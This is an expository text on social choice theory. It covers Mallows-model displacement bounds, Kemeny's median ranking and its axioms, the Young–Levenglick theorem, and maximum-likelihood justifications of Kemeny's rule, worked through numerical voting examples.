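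At φ = 0.5, a candidate is five or more places from its position in the central ranking with probability at most 0.0625, and ten or more places away with probability at most 0.002. Summing the bound over all t shows that the average displacement is at most 2φ/(1 − φ), which is two places at φ = 0.5 and 18 at φ = 0.9. None of these bounds depends on the number of candidates.

When votes are very noisy, the bound is of little use for small displacements. At φ = 0.9, it exceeds 1 for every displacement below seven places. But the probability does decline geometrically, since Bhatnagar and Peled also show that it is at least ½φ²ᵗ⁻¹ when t is small compared with the number of candidates.

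Braverman and Mossel gave a looser version of the upper bound, 2φᵗ/(1 − φ), which is ten times as large at φ = 0.9. The probability falls so quickly with t that adding the bounds for all the candidates still gives a useful result. In a vote over 1,000 candidates with φ = 0.5, the probability that any candidate is displaced by 18 or more places is at most 1,000 × 2 × 0.5¹⁸, or less than 1 percent. More generally, the largest displacement in a vote is very unlikely to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

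### The same φ with more candidates

How much disagreement a given φ implies depends on the number of candidates. At φ = 0.5, a vote disagrees with the central ranking on an average of 30 percent of the pairs when there are three candidates, 16 percent when there are ten, and 2 percent when there are 100.

This happens because a new candidate joins at the bottom of the central ranking and passes at most φ/(1 − φ) others on average. The expected distance therefore grows at most linearly with the number of candidates, while the number of pairs grows quadratically. Boehmer and colleagues prove that for any fixed φ below 1, the share of misordered pairs goes to zero as the number of candidates grows. Candidates added this way are increasingly weak, and voters hardly ever confuse them with those at the top.

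They recommend setting the expected distance as a fraction of m(m − 1)/4, its value under purely random voting, and then solving for φ. With ten candidates, a φ of about 0.73 gives the same relative disagreement as φ = 0.5 does with three.

Which approach is more realistic depends on where the extra candidates come from. Boehmer and colleagues examined college football rankings, Spotify charts and Tour de France stage results, and found that relative disagreement stayed about the same when the number of candidates changed. A fixed φ would not produce this pattern. They think a fixed φ could suit published lists of the best smartphones, where each phone added to a longer list is probably worse than those already on it.

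The choice matters when comparing values of φ. Boehmer and colleagues imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and then estimates φ = 0.5 for the first set and φ = 0.9 for the second. These values aren't directly comparable because the rankings differ in length, so the company can't conclude from them alone that opinions differ more about the provocative advertisements.

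## Kemeny's median ranking and its axioms, 1959 to 1978

In *Mathematics without Numbers*, Kemeny (1959) started from the votes alone, whereas Condorcet and Mallows had started from a central ranking and asked how votes come to differ from it. He considered a group of experts who rank the same candidates differently, and looked for a ranking that could represent the group as an average represents a set of numbers.

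To average rankings, we first have to decide how far apart two rankings are, and Kendall tau, Cayley's distance and the discrete distance give different answers. In 1959, Kemeny listed conditions that a reasonable distance should meet and stated that only one distance meets them all. The proof is in Kemeny and Snell (1978), *Mathematical Models in the Social Sciences*, first published in 1962.

Kemeny allowed rankings to contain ties. Can and Storcken (2013) list his conditions under the names metric, betweenness, neutrality, reducibility and normalization:

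- Metric: the distance is zero only between identical rankings, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through another ranking never makes it shorter.
- Betweenness: if ranking S lies between R and T, the distance from R to T is the distance from R to S plus the distance from S to T. S lies between them if, on every pair, it agrees with R or with T, or ties the pair when R and T order it oppositely.
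- Neutrality: renaming the candidates changes no distance.
- Reducibility: if two rankings differ only within a block of neighboring candidates, we can ignore all the other candidates.
- Normalization: the smallest distance between two different rankings is 1.

Can and Storcken proved that reducibility is redundant, because the other four conditions already single out the same distance.

Three candidates are enough to see how the conditions work. Let t be the distance between two rankings that differ by a swap of the top two candidates, and s the distance for a swap of the bottom two. Two routes lead from abc to its reverse:

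abc → bac → bca → cba, of length t + s + t

abc → acb → cab → cba, of length s + t + s

Betweenness makes both lengths equal to the distance from abc to cba, so 2t + s = 2s + t, and t = s. A disagreement about first place must therefore count as much as one about last place. Betweenness is probably the first axiom to question if first place should count for more.

A ranking that ties a and b lies between one that puts a just above b and one that puts b just above a, and by neutrality it is equally far from both, so breaking a tie counts half as much as reversing a pair. Since the smallest distance is 1, breaking a tie adds 1 to the distance and reversing a pair adds 2. For rankings without ties, Kemeny's distance is therefore twice the Kendall tau distance. Doubling every distance does not change which ranking is closest to the votes, so we can keep using Kendall tau and count a tie against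 an order as half a disagreement.

### Median or mean

For numbers, the median minimizes the sum of the distances to the data, and the mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances. Kemeny extended both ideas to rankings. The median ranking, now called the Kemeny ranking, has the smallest total distance to the votes, and this total is the Kemeny score. The mean ranking has the smallest sum of squared distances. Kemeny left open which of the two a group should use.

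Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, argued for the median with an example of 41 voters, of whom 21 voted abc, 5 bca, 4 cab and 11 cba. The median ranking is abc, which more than half of the voters chose. Its total distance from the votes is 51, against 60 for bac. But the sum of squared distances is 135 for abc and 106 for bac, so the mean ranking is bac.

Most of this reversal comes from the 11 voters who chose cba. Moving from abc to bac reduces their distance from 3 to 2, which takes 5 off the squared total for each of them. For each of the 21 abc voters, the same move adds only 1. Young's complaint is that the 11 voters get extra influence over the order of a and b because they hold an unusual opinion about c. (Squaring does have a use in divided groups, where it keeps the consensus from straying too far from either side.)

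### The score and the pairwise vote matrix

The Kemeny score adds up disagreements voter by voter, but we can also add them up pair by pair. If a ranking R places x above y, the voters who disagree with it on that pair are the N(y, x) who place y above x. The score is therefore

K(R) = Σ N(y, x), summed over all pairs with x above y in R.

This formula depends on the votes only through the pairwise vote matrix. Once we have counted the pairs, comparing two rankings takes no more work for a million voters than for ten.

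Each pair contributes at least the votes of its minority. If R goes against the majority, the pair contributes the majority's votes instead, which is more by exactly the majority margin. So

K(R) = (all minority votes) + (the margins of the majorities that R overrules).

The first part is the same for every ranking. In the profile of 13 voters, the minority votes add up to 5 + 2 + 6 = 13, and the six rankings score as follows:

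| Ranking | Majorities it overrules | Margins | Kemeny score |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | c over a | 1 | 14 |
| bca | a over b | 3 | 16 |
| bac | a over b, c over a | 3 + 1 | 17 |
| cab | b over c | 9 | 22 |
| acb | b over c, c over a | 9 + 1 | 23 |
| cba | b over c, a over b | 9 + 3 | 25 |

The Kemeny ranking is abc. Its score is 14 because the six abc voters are at distance 0 from it and the other seven are each at distance 2.

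The scores of a ranking and its reverse always add up to the total number of pairwise votes, here 13 × 3 = 39, because every voter agrees with one of them on each pair. The ranking with the worst score is therefore the reverse of a Kemeny ranking.

### Why a Condorcet winner comes first

Suppose x beats every other candidate by a majority, but some Kemeny ranking does not put x first. Then some candidate y stands immediately above x. Swapping them leaves every other pair in the same order and lowers the score by the margin of x over y. But a Kemeny ranking already has the lowest possible score, so x must come first.

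The same argument shows that no candidate in a Kemeny ranking loses to the one directly below it. It also shows that if every candidate in a group beats every candidate outside it, the group ranks above all the others. But the order of candidates further apart can contradict the majority preference, as it does for a and c in the ranking abc.

The mean ranking has no such guarantee. In the 41-voter example, a beats b by 25 to 16 and c by 21 to 20, yet the mean ranking puts b first. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) consider this an excellent reason to prefer the median and note that Kemeny did not mention it.

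### Ties in the result

Several rankings can share the lowest score. If three voters choose abc, bca and cab, each pairwise majority is 2 to 1, so the minority votes total 3. Each of these three rankings overrules one majority with a margin of 1, so all three are Kemeny rankings with a score of 4. Each candidate comes first in one of them. The candidates' positions in the votes are symmetric, so only a separate tie-breaking rule can choose one ranking.

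A single ranking with all three candidates tied scores 3 × 3 × ½ = 4.5, which is worse than 4, because each of the three voters is half a disagreement away from it on each of three pairs.

Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, set out the general principle that if no vote contains ties, there is always a median ranking without ties. Ordering the members of any tied group in a proposed consensus one way, and then in reverse, gives two rankings whose scores average to the score of the tied version, so at least one of them is no worse.

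When voters report ties, a tied consensus can be strictly better. Suppose four voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and three consider them equal. Placing a above b produces 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 disagreements, while tying them produces 3.5. For a single pair, a tie is best whenever the number of voters who report a tie exceeds the margin between the other two groups.

Some applications require ties regardless of the voters' preferences. An organization may want its staff sorted into performance categories of fixed sizes, or a survey may need a ranking of only the top few items. Romano and colleagues treat both tasks as the same problem of finding the median among rankings whose tied groups have permitted sizes, and offer a fast approximate method.

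They also show that incomplete votes require a decision about how to treat unranked items. Suppose a respondent names the three most trusted of seven news sources. We could ignore every pair that involves an unnamed source, or we could treat the four unnamed sources as tied below the other three. Romano and colleagues instead prefer to count each named source as above each unnamed one and ignore pairs of unnamed sources, because the respondent did not compare them.

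### The theorem of Young and Levenglick

Kemeny's conditions justify the distance but don't explain why a group should minimize its sum. Young and Levenglick instead asked which properties a voting rule should have. Their 1978 paper proves that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule with the following three properties.

A rule is *neutral* if it treats all candidates alike.

A ranking rule satisfies *reinforcement*, which the 1978 paper calls consistency, if the consensus rankings of two merged groups are exactly the ones the separate groups share, whenever they share at least one. Kemeny's rule has this property because a ranking's score in the merged group is the sum of its scores in the two groups. A ranking with the lowest score in both groups therefore has the lowest total, and any ranking that scores higher than that in either group has a higher total.

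A ranking rule is *Condorcet* if it meets two conditions. When a majority prefers x to y, no consensus ranking puts y directly above x. When x and y tie, swapping them in any consensus ranking where they are adjacent gives another consensus ranking.

The Borda count is neutral and satisfies reinforcement, but it can rank a Condorcet winner second. Duncan Black had proposed electing the Condorcet winner if one exists and using the Borda count otherwise. Young and Levenglick call this somewhat ad hoc, and their theorem gives a principled way to combine the strengths of the Condorcet and Borda approaches.

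The first step of the proof shows that such a rule can depend only on the majority margins. Suppose profiles P and P′ have the same margins, and profile Q has exactly opposite margins. In P and Q together every pair is tied, so we can swap neighbors freely and the rule must return all m! rankings. The same holds for P′ and Q together. When all three profiles are merged, reinforcement therefore gives the consensus of P, because P′ and Q are completely tied, and also the consensus of P′, because P and Q are completely tied. P and P′ must then have the same consensus.

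Young and Levenglick then treat the margins as coordinates of a point in space. They use convex geometry to show that any rule with the three properties must divide this space among the rankings along the same boundaries as Kemeny's rule.

They also prove a stronger version, in which the Condorcet condition applies only to a candidate that ties with every other. Only three rules then qualify: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses Kemeny's rankings, and the rule that always declares all rankings tied. Of these, only Kemeny's rule returns the voter's own ranking when there is a single voter.

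### Reinforcement fails for winners

The theorem concerns whole rankings. Young and Levenglick also proved that if we want only a winner, reinforcement and the Condorcet principle are incompatible for three or more candidates.

Doubling the 13-voter profile gives a group with 12 votes for abc, 10 for bca and 4 for cab. Its Kemeny ranking is still abc, so a wins. A second group has 10 votes for acb and 9 for cab, and a wins there too, beating c by 10 to 9 and b by 19 to 0. When the groups merge into one of 45 voters, c beats both a and b by 23 to 22, so c wins even though a won in each group separately.

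Kemeny's rule still satisfies reinforcement for rankings here, because the axiom applies only when the groups have the same ranking, and these groups had abc and acb. Cases like this one arise under every rule that elects Condorcet winners, because whichever candidate the rule elects in a cycle loses to some other candidate. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) lists this as one of two main objections to Condorcet's principle. The other is Hervé Moulin's 1988 result that under any such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by not voting.

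Reinforcement for rankings is a fairly modest requirement because it applies only when two groups agree on the complete order, which they will seldom do with ten candidates.

### Local stability

Young later replaced the Condorcet condition with a requirement that any set of candidates ranked consecutively in the consensus keep the same order if all other candidates are deleted from the votes. He called this local stability in 1988 and local independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1994.

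Kemeny's rule is locally stable, meaning that any block of consecutive alternatives in a Kemeny ranking is in the best order for those alternatives taken alone. Rearranging the block doesn't affect any pair with a member outside it, so a better order of the block would also lower the score of the whole ranking, which is already as low as possible.

In this version, Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that is neutral, anonymous (it treats all voters alike) and Pareto (if everyone ranks x above y, so does the consensus), and that satisfies reinforcement and local stability. Young derives this from the 1978 theorem. If p voters prefer x and a smaller number q prefer y, with no other candidates, then q voters from each side form a balanced group, for which both orders must be tied. The remaining p − q voters all prefer x, so their consensus is xy by the Pareto condition, and reinforcement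 makes xy the consensus of the full group too. The majority therefore decides between two candidates, and local stability extends this to any two neighbors in a longer ranking, as the Condorcet condition requires.

Young remarks that almost all rules used in practice satisfy reinforcement. Ranked pairs, which accepts the strongest majorities first, is an exception. It has the other four properties but can return a different ranking from Kemeny's, so by the theorem it must violate reinforcement.

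### Three weak candidates and 100 voters

Young illustrates local stability with 100 voters and three serious candidates. Candidate a beats b by 51 to 49 and c by 54 to 46, and b beats c by 68 to 32. The Borda scores are 105 for a, 117 for b and 78 for c, so the Borda order is bac. Kemeny's rule gives abc, which agrees with all three majorities.

Political strategists now add three weak candidates, d, e and f, who each lose to a, b and c. The Borda order becomes cabdef. This reverses the earlier order of a, b and c, although no voter has changed their mind about them.

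The order changes because the Borda count includes the size of each win, so c's large wins over the weak newcomers make up for its losses to a and b. Candidate a receives 58, 60 and 62 votes against the newcomers, which brings its Borda score to 285. To finish ahead of a, c must have received at least 208 votes against the newcomers. Candidate b finishes behind a, so it must have received at most 167.

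Kemeny's rule gives abcdfe. The serious candidates rank above the newcomers because each of them beats every newcomer, and local stability then keeps them in the order abc. The newcomers can't change that order, by whatever margins they lose.

### Arrow's condition

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 independence condition is stronger. It requires the group's order of any two candidates to depend only on how the voters order those two. Kemeny's rule violates it, as the example of the 13 voters shows. Their Kemeny ranking abc places a above c, but if b withdraws, c beats a by 7 to 6. Local stability doesn't prevent this reversal, because a and c are not adjacent in the ranking.

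In practice, supporters of a could gain by persuading b to stand. Candidate b is not an obvious spoiler, since it has the highest Borda score of the three.

Young replies that, by Arrow's theorem, every reasonable rule violates full independence once there are more than two candidates, so it is more useful to ask how much independence a rule can keep. He argues that Kemeny's rule keeps a significant amount, because nobody can manipulate it from below by adding inferior candidates or from above by adding attractive but infeasible ones.

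That answers the 100-voter example well, but it doesn't remove the problem with the 13 voters. Under Kemeny's rule, a newcomer who loses to all the serious candidates can't change their order, but one who beats some of them and loses to others still can.

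## Why the Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood ranking: Young's result of 1988 and its conditions

The axioms of Young and Levenglick uniquely determine Kemeny's rule without assuming that a true ranking exists. In 1988 Young derived the same rule by assuming that a true ranking exists and finding the ranking that makes the votes most probable. According to Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, Hays had suggested this maximum-likelihood estimate in 1960 and Feigin and Cohen had derived it for the Mallows model in 1978, but they did not connect it with Kemeny's rule.

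### The proof

Let r be a possible central ranking and v₁, …, vₙ the votes. Under the Mallows model, the vote vᵢ has probability φ^d(vᵢ, r) / Z. If the voters err independently, the probability of the whole profile is the product of n such terms. Multiplying powers of φ adds their exponents, and the sum of the distances is the Kemeny score K(r), so

L(r) = φ^K(r) / Zⁿ.

Taking logarithms, with θ = −ln φ, gives

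ln L(r) = −θ × K(r) − n ln Z(θ).

The second term is the same for every r. To see why, take any two rankings and rename the candidates so that the first ranking turns into the second. Renaming changes no distance, so the two rankings have equally many rankings at each distance from them. Z adds up φᵈ over these distances, so it depends on φ and the number of candidates but not on which ranking is central. (*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) credits this to the "right-invariance" of the distance, the technical name for the same symmetry.)

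Only −θ × K(r) is left to compare. For any θ above 0, it is largest when K(r) is smallest, so the most likely rankings are exactly the Kemeny rankings.

We don't need to know θ to find the most likely ranking, as long as θ is positive. At θ = 0 the votes are uniformly random, so all rankings are equally likely. If θ were negative, voters would be wrong more often than right, and the most likely ranking would be the one with the highest Kemeny score, which is the reverse of a Kemeny ranking.

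The step about Z fails if the true ranking may contain ties. Suppose there are two candidates, and the truth may be that a is better, that b is better, or that they are equal. Count a tie against an order as half a disagreement, as before, and let φ = 0.25. If a is better, Z = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, but if they are equal, Z = 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. Now let one voter report ab and another ba. All three possible truths have a score of 1, but the likelihood is 0.25/1.75² = 0.082 for ab and for ba, and 0.25/2² = 0.063 for the tie.

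Pivato proves more generally that minimizing the total distance gives the maximum-likelihood estimate if the set of possible answers looks the same from every point in it, as the set of strict rankings does. Otherwise, the method amounts to assuming in advance that some answers are more plausible than others. In Pivato's example with 500 voters and answers between −1 and 1, taking the median amounts to assuming a prior concentrated around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

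### Thirteen voters again

The profile of 13 voters contains 39 pairwise votes. The ranking abc agrees with 25 of them and disagrees with 14, so its likelihood is proportional to p²⁵(1 − p)¹⁴, where p is the probability of a correct comparison. The runner-up, bca, agrees with 23 and disagrees with 16. The ratio of abc's likelihood to bca's is therefore p²/(1 − p)², or 1/φ².

| φ | p | How many times as likely abc is as bca | Probability of abc, with equal priors |
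|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 0.62 | 0.617 | 2.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

The ranking abc comes first in every row, but how confident we should be in it depends heavily on φ. It disagrees with two fewer pairwise votes than bca does. That difference is strong evidence for abc over bca if voters rarely make mistakes, but very weak evidence if they are barely better than a coin toss. At φ = 0.9, abc is still the best estimate, but it is probably false. Anyone who reports a Kemeny ranking as the likely truth should therefore also report an estimate of φ.

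### Condorcet's model gives the same estimate

Young analyzed Condorcet's model, which allows a voter's pairwise preferences to form cycles. The Mallows model excludes such cycles, so the two distributions differ, and it isn't obvious that they should give the same maximum-likelihood ranking.

Let M be the number of pairs. In Condorcet's model, nM − K(r) judgments agree with r and K(r) disagree, so the likelihood is

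p^(nM − K(r)) × (1 − p)^K(r) = p^(nM) × φ^K(r).

This is the Mallows likelihood multiplied by (pᴹZ)ⁿ, where pᴹZ is the probability that a single pass through the pairs yields a ranking. This probability doesn't depend on which ranking is true. For three candidates at φ = 0.62 it is 0.76, and 0.76¹³ is about 0.03. For the 13 voters, then, each of the six rankings has a likelihood about 3 percent as large under Condorcet's model as under Mallows's. Because the factor is the same for all six, their order and likelihood ratios are the same under both models.

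The match between the Kemeny ranking and the maximum-likelihood answer depends on requiring the truth to be a ranking. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, also study a model in which the truth may be cyclic. For the 13 voters, the most likely truth is then the majority cycle, which disagrees with 13 pairwise votes and is 1.6 times as likely as abc at φ = 0.62. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* uses a similar model because calculations are easier when no voter has to start again after producing a cycle and the comparisons stay independent. But if the candidates really have an order from best to worst, a cycle can't be the right answer, however well it fits the votes.

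### Voters of unequal skill

The proof gives every voter the same θ. If voters have different and known values θᵢ, each vote has its own Z(θᵢ), but none of these depends on r. The log-likelihood is therefore a constant minus

θ₁d(v₁, r) + θ₂d(v₂, r) + … + θₙd(vₙ, r).

The estimate is the ranking that minimizes this weighted Kemeny score. The weight θᵢ equals ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), the log-odds that voter i gets a comparison right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) traces these weights to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that the weights are optimal for a choice between two options.

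The weights rise steeply with skill. A voter who is right nine times in ten has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right six times in ten has 0.41, so the first voter outweighs five like the second. A voter who guesses at random has zero weight. A voter who is usually wrong has a negative weight, which is equivalent to reversing the ballot and giving it a positive weight of the same size.

Small differences in skill can decide a close case. Among the 13 voters, abc beats bca only because six voters chose abc and five chose bca; the two cab voters are equally far from both. If each of the five bca voters has more than 1.2 times the weight of each other voter, bca becomes the estimate. This happens, for example, when the five are right with probability 0.65 and the others with probability 0.617.

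*Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) recommends the same log-odds weights for rankings and describes the result as at least approximately optimal. The pᵢ in the formula refer to raw comparisons, which contain more errors than finished votes, so weights based on finished votes are only approximate.

Often we know that some voters are experts without knowing which ones. Collas (2020), in *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings*, models this with two groups that share a central ranking but differ in spread, and proposes a way to separate them. Ordinary Kemeny is not the maximum-likelihood rule here, even though every voter follows a Mallows model with the same centre.

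The Kemeny ranking may not be the maximum-likelihood ranking when voters differ in reliability and we don't know who is more reliable. Suppose two voters choose acb, two choose bac and one chooses abc. The Kemeny ranking is abc, with 4 pairwise disagreements against 5 for acb and bac. Suppose also that each voter is equally likely to be an expert with φ = 0.1 or a novice with φ = 0.9. Averaging the vote probabilities for the two types gives 0.507 for the central ranking itself, 0.128 for each ranking at distance 1 and 0.083 for each at distance 2. The first disagreement lowers the probability by a factor of about 4, but the second lowers it by a factor of only 1.6. The likelihoods of acb and bac are therefore each about 1.6 times that of abc. If acb is true, the two acb voters could well be experts and the two bac voters novices. If abc is true, four of the five voters made exactly one mistake,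 which is unusual for experts and novices alike.

### Copied votes

We can multiply the n probabilities only if the voters err independently. Suppose that two of the six abc voters simply copied a third. Their ballots then add no information, which leaves four independent votes for abc, five for bca and two for cab. The Kemeny ranking of these eleven votes is bca, with a score of 12 against 14 for abc. We could not detect the copying from the original thirteen ballots alone.

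Independence also matters because without it, as Conitzer and Sandholm prove, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator. For any rule, we can assume that when r is true, only profiles for which the rule returns r can occur. The rule is then never wrong. This noise model is absurd, but the definition allows it unless we require the votes to be independent.

### Priors and the cost of being wrong

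If some rankings were more plausible than others before the vote, Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of r's prior probability to ln L(r). Suppose φ = 0.62 and bca was three times as plausible as abc beforehand. Then bca is still more probable after the 13 votes, because they favor abc by only 2.6 to 1. With 130 votes in the same proportions, they would favor abc by about 14,000 to 1, and a three-to-one prior would hardly matter.

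A prior makes the answer depend on θ. With the original 13 votes, the prior would have to favor bca by more than 100 to 1 at φ = 0.1 to keep it ahead, but only by 1.3 to 1 at φ = 0.9. A prior of Mallows form, which falls by a constant factor for each disagreement with a favored ranking, is equivalent to one extra weighted vote for that ranking.

Even with equal priors, we may not want the most probable ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues point out that it is the best choice if the loss is 0 for the exact truth and 1 for everything else, so that one swapped pair is as bad as a complete reversal. In *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, Gordon and Truchon (2007) instead look for the ranking with the lowest expected loss, using a loss function chosen to suit the problem, and apply the method to Olympic skating results.

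Suppose the loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order. For the 13 voters, abc is still the best choice at φ = 0.62. At φ = 0.9 it is bac, by a narrow margin. The six rankings are then so close in probability that b is above a with probability 0.505, above c with probability 0.69, and a is above c with probability 0.58. The ranking bac follows the more probable order on every pair, although abc is still the most probable ranking as a whole. (Asking only for the most probable winner is another problem again, with its own answer.)

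### Votes that leave something out

When voters leave candidates out, the likelihood changes, but minimizing disagreements can still maximize it. Suppose each voter lists a top three out of seven. The Mallows model can generate a ranking one position at a time from the top, and stopping after three positions gives a top-three list. The probability of that list is φ raised to the number of disagreements, divided by a constant, provided we count only pairs with at least one listed candidate. Romano and colleagues recommend this scoring for such lists, so their choice also has a likelihood justification under the Mallows model.

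Other omissions do matter. Suppose a voter ranks a, b and c but tells us only that a is above b. The rankings abc, acb and cab are all consistent with this report, so counting disagreements can't separate them. But at φ = 0.5, the report has probability 0.762 if the true ranking is acb and 0.667 if it is abc or cab, because a voter is less likely to reverse two candidates who are further apart in the true ranking. If the voter had compared a with b and never considered c, the probability would be 0.667 in all three cases. We therefore need to know how the report came about as well as what it contains.

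In *A Non-Utilitarian Discrete Choice Model for Preference Aggregation*, Durand, Pascual and Spanjaard consider voters who choose a favorite from larger sets as well as from pairs. They assume that the choices are independent and that the best member of a set is more likely to be chosen than any other given member, by the same factor for sets of every size. The most likely ranking is then the one that disagrees with the fewest choices.

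In their example, three voters rank the candidates abc, three cab, two bac and two cba. When only pairs count, abc, acb and cab tie with 14 disagreements each. Also counting each voter's first choice among all three candidates gives cab 19 disagreements and the other two 21, because five voters rank c first and only three rank a first.

### Other kinds of error

The proof used only one fact about the Kendall tau distance, which is that renaming the candidates doesn't change it. Any other distance with this property leads to a corresponding result. If a vote's probability falls by a constant factor with each unit of that distance, the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total distance to the votes. For the 13 voters, four distances give three different answers:

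| Distance | Most likely ranking |
|---|---|
| Kendall tau | abc |
| Discrete | abc |
| Spearman's (squared displacements) | bac |
| Cayley's | acb, bac and cba, tied |

The discrete distance selects the most common ballot. With Spearman's distance, the estimate is the Borda order, as Pivato shows, so choosing between Kemeny and Borda here means choosing a model of how voters make mistakes. Cayley's distance gives a tie between three rankings that nobody voted for. Each is one swap from every ballot cast, and one of them, cba, has the worst Kemeny score of any ranking.

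A milder change keeps pairwise comparisons but lets voters distinguish the best candidate from the worst more reliably than they distinguish neighbors. In *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon let the probability of a correct comparison be p(k), where k is the number of places between the two candidates in the true ranking. Each pairwise vote that agrees with a proposed ranking then has weight ln[p(k)/(1 − p(k))], so votes about distant candidates count for more.

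They give an example with nine voters, whose pairwise vote matrix is:

| | above a | above b | above c | above d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **b** | 4 | – | 5 | 7 |
| **c** | 4 | 4 | – | 6 |
| **d** | 4 | 2 | 3 | – |

The majorities contain no cycle and form the ranking abcd, which is therefore the Kemeny ranking, with 33 pairwise votes in its favor against 32 for bacd. Suppose voters are right with probability 0.51 about neighbors, 0.71 about candidates two places apart and 0.80 about candidates three places apart. The weights are then 0.04, 0.92 and 1.38. The 5 to 4 majority for a over b hardly counts, because voters can barely tell neighbors apart under this assumption. The order of a and b is instead decided by their comparisons with d, the weakest candidate. Seven voters place b above d, and only five place a above d. This makes bacd 2.4 times as likely as abcd,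 so the maximum-likelihood ranking puts the Condorcet winner, a, second.

The estimate also depends on how accuracy grows with the distance between two candidates in the ranking. The example uses p(k) = p^(1/k), with which the estimate returns to abcd once p, the accuracy on neighbors, exceeds about 0.705. For three candidates, Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon find exact thresholds for a different family of functions. By these thresholds, if the 13 voters are right about neighbors with probability 0.617, the estimate changes from abc to bac once their accuracy on the best against the worst exceeds about 0.68.

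That increase is modest, and finished Mallows votes already show one of about the same size, from 0.617 to 0.69. But in the Mallows model the increase comes from discarding cycles and doesn't affect the estimate. Only a difference in the raw comparisons affects it. So it is not enough to reject Kemeny's rule that voters seldom confuse the best candidate with the worst in their finished votes.

### Which other rules are maximum-likelihood estimators?

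Young started from a noise model and derived the maximum-likelihood rule. In 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm started from familiar voting rules and asked which of them are maximum-likelihood estimators for at least one noise model. They required votes to be independent and identically distributed, and they considered separately the cases where the unknown truth is a whole ranking and where it is only a winner.

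| Rule | How it orders the candidates | True ranking | True winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules (plurality, Borda, veto) | by points for each position in a vote | yes | yes |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places | yes, with a qualification | no |
| Bucklin | by how far down the ballots we must go before a majority has included the candidate | no | no |
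| Copeland | by pairwise wins minus losses | no | no |
| Maximin | by the candidate's worst pairwise result | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | accepts the strongest majorities first | no | no |

For each "yes" they constructed a noise model. The "no" entries all rest on one argument about consistency. Suppose a rule returns the outcome s for each of two groups of voters. If the rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator, s maximizes the probability of each group's votes. When votes are independent, the probability of all the votes together is the product of these two probabilities, so s maximizes that as well. A rule that returns s for each group but something else for the merged group therefore can't be a maximum-likelihood estimator under any such noise model.

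Under STV, a candidate can win in each of two groups and still lose when the groups are merged. In one group of 13 voters, three vote cab, four abc and six bac. Candidate c is eliminated first, its three votes pass to a, and a wins by 7 to 6. A second group has the same votes with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. In the merged group, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first.

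The argument is closely related to Young and Levenglick's reinforcement axiom and also applies to Kemeny's rule. Kemeny's rule satisfies the axiom as an estimator of the whole ranking, but not as a way of choosing only a winner, because a can win in two groups separately while c wins in the merged group of 45. So if votes are independent and identically distributed and the best candidate is the only unknown, no noise model can make the top of the Kemeny ranking the maximum-likelihood winner in every election.

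*Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, by Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, later showed that a ranking rule that treats all candidates alike is a maximum-likelihood rule exactly when it can be expressed as a scoring rule, in which each vote gives points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. To get the points from a probability model, we take the logarithms of the vote probabilities. To get the probabilities from the points, we raise 2 to the power of the points and divide by the total, which is the same for every true ranking because the rule treats candidates alike. Kemeny's rule is one of these scoring rules, since each vote gives a ranking one point for each pair of candidates on which they agree.

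They also corrected the entry for STV. The original noise model required some errors to be infinitely less likely than others, which ordinary probabilities can achieve only if the number of voters is limited. So STV is a maximum-likelihood rule for any fixed maximum number of voters, but not when the number of voters is unlimited.

A noise model is by itself a weak reason to use a voting rule. For example, Conitzer and Sandholm constructed a model under which the Borda count gives the maximum-likelihood ranking. Under this model, with three candidates and the true ranking abc, the votes abc, bac, acb, bca, cab and cba have probabilities in the ratio 18 : 12 : 9 : 4 : 3 : 2. Voters are thus more likely to swap the top two candidates than the bottom two, for no evident reason. A model based on Spearman's distance also yields the Borda count, with a more natural pattern of errors, so a rule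 doesn't determine its noise model.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, use this difference in quality to compare rules. They find the model behind Kemeny's rule extremely natural but see no simple interpretation of the model for scoring rules. They also ask whether a single function can serve both as a distance to the nearest unanimous profile and as the negative logarithm of a vote's probability, up to a constant. The Kendall tau distance serves both purposes for Kemeny's rule. Of the four rules they compare, they place Kemeny first and plurality a close second, while STV fails the test completely.

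### How far the result justifies the rule

If votes are independent draws from one Mallows model, the Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking. Whether real votes come from such a model is an empirical question, and the proof provides no evidence that they do. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, says that, on the view behind the model, voters would all agree if they made no errors of judgment. People who want different things from an election don't fit that description, even if their ballots fit the model statistically.

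Young conceded that the probability model is almost certainly wrong in detail, but he defended the rule on the ground that variations of Arrow's axioms also lead to it. Pivato combines the two approaches by showing that, among the rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike and return the shared ranking when all voters agree, Kemeny's is the only one that is both locally stable and a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model. We can therefore justify Kemeny's rule without knowing the exact distribution of errors if we assume that voters err independently and in the same way, and require local stability.

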